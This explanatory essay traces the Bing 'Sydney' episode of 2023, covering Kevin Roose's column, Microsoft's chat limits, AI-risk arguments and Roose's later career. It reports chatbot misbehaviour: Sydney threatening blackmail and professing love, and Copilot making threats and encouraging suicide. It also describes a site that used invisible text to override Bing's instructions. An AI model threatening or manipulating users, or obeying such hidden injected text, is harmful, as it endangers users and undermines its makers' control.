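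The Times published Roose's column and the log on Thursday 16 February. A week later Pirate Wires, a newsletter with a low opinion of both Roose and the Times, pointed out that screenshots of Sydney had saturated social media since the launch. Roose's conversation may have drawn such a large reaction because the screenshots showed what Pirate Wires called "alleged conversations" with "random, largely anonymous users", while Roose was a named columnist who had praised the product a week earlier, and his newspaper printed the whole exchange.

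### What the column, the log and the podcasts added

In his column, Roose described Bing as having two personas, Search Bing and Sydney. He compared the first to a cheerful but erratic reference librarian and the second to a moody teenager trapped in a second-rate search engine. He concluded that the chatbot was "not ready for human contact". He no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models, and worried instead that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things.

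Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, that most people would use it for homework and shopping, and that it could talk about hacking and viruses but not act on what it said. He also suggested that his questions about dark fantasies might have made an unhinged reply more likely.

The caveats were easy to lose as the story spread. Roose had written that he was "deeply unsettled, even frightened". The next day, The Irish Times ran his column as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), keeping the caveats in the text but dropping the "even" from the headline. Fortune ran a headline that morning about Bing "telling users it loves them", though Roose is the only such user in Pringle's article.

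Pringle based that article on the log, which McGregor and the Bergen researchers also analysed. Without it, later critics would have had only Roose's account of the conversation and could not have shown how much he had prompted the chatbot.

Evidence that anything depended on the podcasts is much harder to find. Pringle's article appeared at 6:41 a.m. on Friday, within an hour of The Daily's usual release time, and cites the published transcript. Mollman's Saturday article quotes the column. Neither mentions The Daily or Hard Fork. The Daily surely took the story to many people who had not read the column, but nobody has measured its separate effect.

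Roose's interviews with Thompson and Griscom kept the story going. The Next Big Idea Club introduced Griscom's interview by claiming that the transcript had "set the internet ablaze".

### Microsoft cuts the conversations short

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, talked to Roose on Wednesday 15 February, the day before the column came out. He called the chat "part of the learning process" and said, "This is exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having". He was glad it was happening in the open. Scott could not say why Bing had told Roose it loved him, but he thought the length and range of the chat might have contributed. He said Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversations.

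Scott had reason to take the matter seriously because in 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users manipulated it into making racist statements. Earlier in February he had told Hard Fork that the company "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes. Fortune (2023) called it debatable whether Microsoft had solved them.

On Friday 17 February, in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced the limits: five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Microsoft cleared the earlier messages so that they would not confuse the model. By the following week, Bing was also ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

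Many users hated the change. Some called the new version useless and said Microsoft had "lobotomized" it, and others blamed Roose. The Next Big Idea Club described an army of Sydney-loving trolls who accused him of killing their girlfriend.

Microsoft began relaxing its chat limits within days. On 21 February it raised them to six turns per session and 60 per day. "We intend to bring back longer chats," it wrote in *The new Bing and Edge*, an announcement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft also said in the announcement that it would test a setting that let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. The session limit then rose to 10 turns, to 15, and in early June to 30, with 300 turns per day.

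A five-turn limit would have ended Roose's conversation at about the point where he asked about the chatbot's rules. A 15-turn limit would have let him raise the shadow self, but the conversation would have ended one reply before the chatbot said "I want to be alive." Even the June limit would have ended it 14 turns before the chatbot declared its love.

Roose has recalled an earlier cap of 11 replies, but he is probably mistaken. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports that Bing launched with no limit and that the first one was five. *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, reports that Bing forced a restart after three or four questions. Microsoft may have tested unannounced limits, so an 11-reply cap is possible, but there is no good evidence for it.

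### Did Roose's story cause the limits?

The cap came one day after Roose's column, but the column may not have been the only cause. On Wednesday, before the column appeared, Microsoft had already written that long sessions could go wrong and that it might add a tool for starting over.

However, that post doesn't clearly show that Microsoft was acting independently of Roose. Scott spoke to Roose on the same Wednesday, so the company knew about his conversation with Sydney before the public did. In the post, Microsoft also thanks testers for "a few 2 hour chat sessions", and Roose's may well have been one of them.

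On Wednesday, Microsoft said the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions and that it was considering an optional reset. On Friday, it limited sessions to five questions. Something had made the company much more cautious in two days, and Roose's column was the most prominent possible cause.

Other accounts of the chatbot's behavior were also circulating, though. The chatbot had threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar with blackmail and exposure, and he had posted a recording. Fortune (2023) repeated a Washington Post report of an exchange in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" on learning that it was talking to a journalist. Microsoft would have faced bad publicity that week even without Roose. His story probably led the company to limit the chatbot sooner and more strictly, but some kind of limit was already likely.

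The Daily's episode probably had little to do with it, since it came out on the morning of the day Microsoft announced the cap.

### A warning shot, or a poor example?

People who wanted stricter control of AI immediately used Sydney to argue their case. On 17 February, TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* quoted Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI safety company Conjecture. He called Sydney "a warning shot" and said he expected this type of system to become "existentially dangerous". Leahy compared the training that makes chatbots polite to a smiley-face mask that stays on until someone pushes too far.

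TIME's article mentions Roose in only part of a sentence. It opens with Marvin von Hagen, the student whom Bing had called a threat. Leahy complained that the system threatened its users and did not do what its makers wanted, an argument he could have made without Roose's conversation.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, relied on Roose much more directly. He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argued that language models may be forming their own objectives, and that nobody has a way to find out what those objectives are.

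Russell reasons that a language model learns from its training data to imitate human writing, and people usually write with a goal, such as selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. He thinks it reasonable to expect the model to learn these goals as "modes", much as it learns separate languages. Once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model will tend to choose words that serve that mode's goal. In Roose's conversation, he wrote, something appeared to activate the "marry me" goal. He quoted four of the chatbot's love messages and urged readers to read the original log.

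The log supports part of this. The chatbot settled into a recognisable kind of talk and kept returning to it. It is less clear whether it was choosing its words to win Roose over. Calling his Valentine's dinner boring was a strange way to do that, and the chatbot repeated the same three closing questions long after they had failed. That doesn't settle the question, because many human suitors do no better and the model had learned from human writing.

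Russell also made the chatbot look more single-minded than it was. He listed garden rakes among the subjects that failed to distract it, although the request about rakes was the only one that worked. He described Microsoft's "panicked response" as a limit of five prompts but did not mention that the limit had been raised to 30 more than seven weeks before the hearing.

Some people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously thought Sydney was a poor example of it. *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, an article from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, is most concerned about systems that pursue goals and seek power to achieve them. It doubts that Bing had goals in that sense, so it does not count the chatbot's threats among the most worrying kinds of behaviour.

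This conflicts with Russell's view, but less so with Leahy's. Leahy's warning depends on only two premises, that a large company had released a system it could neither predict nor control, and that later systems would be more capable. In its own account of the week, Microsoft more or less conceded the first.

Russell proposed basic legal safety requirements, with removal from the market for systems that violate them. He based this proposal on a much broader argument about how little anyone understands such models, with Sydney as one vivid example. There is little basis for crediting Roose's conversation with any particular piece of legislation.

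### The year chatbots became boring

Roose has made the largest claims for the story's influence. In February 2024, in a Times column that the Australian site The Nightly ran as *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he called his account of Sydney "probably the most consequential thing I'll ever write". He wrote that Microsoft had given Bing a lobotomy and that other companies had then stripped their chatbots of anything like a strong personality. He had heard that engineers at one company listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as the top priority for a coming release. There was also a craft beer called Sydney Loves Kevin. The notes for that month's anniversary episode of Hard Fork said that "chatbots haven't been the same" since the night of the conversation.

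Roose thought Microsoft was right to pull Sydney back, and he did not miss it. But he found the leading chatbots dull and over-cautious, and regretted that the backlash had convinced companies that blandness was their only protection. He thought Microsoft should have renamed its chatbot "Larry From Accounting" instead of Copilot.

The column is good evidence that an experienced tester found chatbots tame in early 2024, but weaker evidence that he had made them so. The story about the engineers is second-hand, and Roose himself offers another explanation, which is that AI companies sell to large corporations that won't tolerate outbursts. ChatGPT was also fairly polite before anyone outside Microsoft's testing had used Sydney. Bing was the exception in February 2023, so some of what looks like a change across the industry was Bing becoming more like other chatbots.

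Microsoft had made Sydney much harder to reach but had not removed it altogether. In the spring of 2023, Cristiano Giardina built a website, Bring Sydney Back, with a message in invisible type that overrode Bing's instructions and brought the persona back. Two weeks after Roose's anniversary column, news outlets reported that users had got Copilot to make threats and, in some cases, to encourage suicide. Microsoft said these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that nobody would see such responses in normal use.

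### "I hate Kevin Roose"

In August 2024, Roose wrote in a Times article excerpted by Longreads that for months after the Sydney story, readers had sent him screenshots of chatbots that turned hostile when his name came up. He believed the models had learned from the coverage to connect him with the demise of a famous chatbot, and wrote that "they saw me as a threat." The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared his position to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes its enemies for eternity.

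Roose's best example came from Llama 3.1, a Meta model with no connection to Bing. A user asked, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" and got a rant of several paragraphs that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose."

The words "these days" are a clue that the user was running a demonstration designed for talking to Sydney inside Llama's base model, which Meta had not yet trained to act as an assistant. The example is therefore good evidence that Llama had learned the Sydney story well enough to play Sydney, but little evidence of how an ordinary chatbot would treat Roose.

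The web developer Baldur Bjarnason rejected the idea that the model held a grudge. He argued that a model produces the most plausible response, so the rant meant only that people online commonly respond to Roose's name with dislike. This explains the rant without a vengeful AI, but it leaves out the role the model was playing. It is also odd that a model imitating Sydney would hate Roose, because Sydney adores him in the log. The hatred more likely came from what people wrote afterwards, including fans who blamed him for Sydney's disappearance.

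### Roose after Sydney

Roose stayed at the Times for more than three years after the conversation. In June 2026 he announced that he and Casey Newton would leave in August to start their own company (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). In his farewell, *Leaving The Times*, Roose traced his love of podcasting to around 2018, when he guest-hosted an episode of The Daily about a right-wing Facebook news outlet and got more praise than for anything he had written in print. The farewell does not mention Sydney, although two years earlier he had considered his column about it the most consequential of his career.

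Roose now writes for The Atlantic and hosts Machine Gods, a podcast about AI, with Newton in partnership with NPR, according to his website. His book *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to build superintelligent AI, came out in October 2026. CBS News took the headline of its interview about the book, *Kevin Roose on AI*, from his remark that people now face "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". That is close to his concern in 2023, when he worried less about chatbots getting facts wrong than about their ability to persuade people.

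Sydney has become a smaller part of how others introduce Roose. The programme description for WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, a November 2026 interview with David Remnick, covers data centres, job losses, AI agents that went rogue in experiments and fears of human extinction, but does not mention the chatbot.
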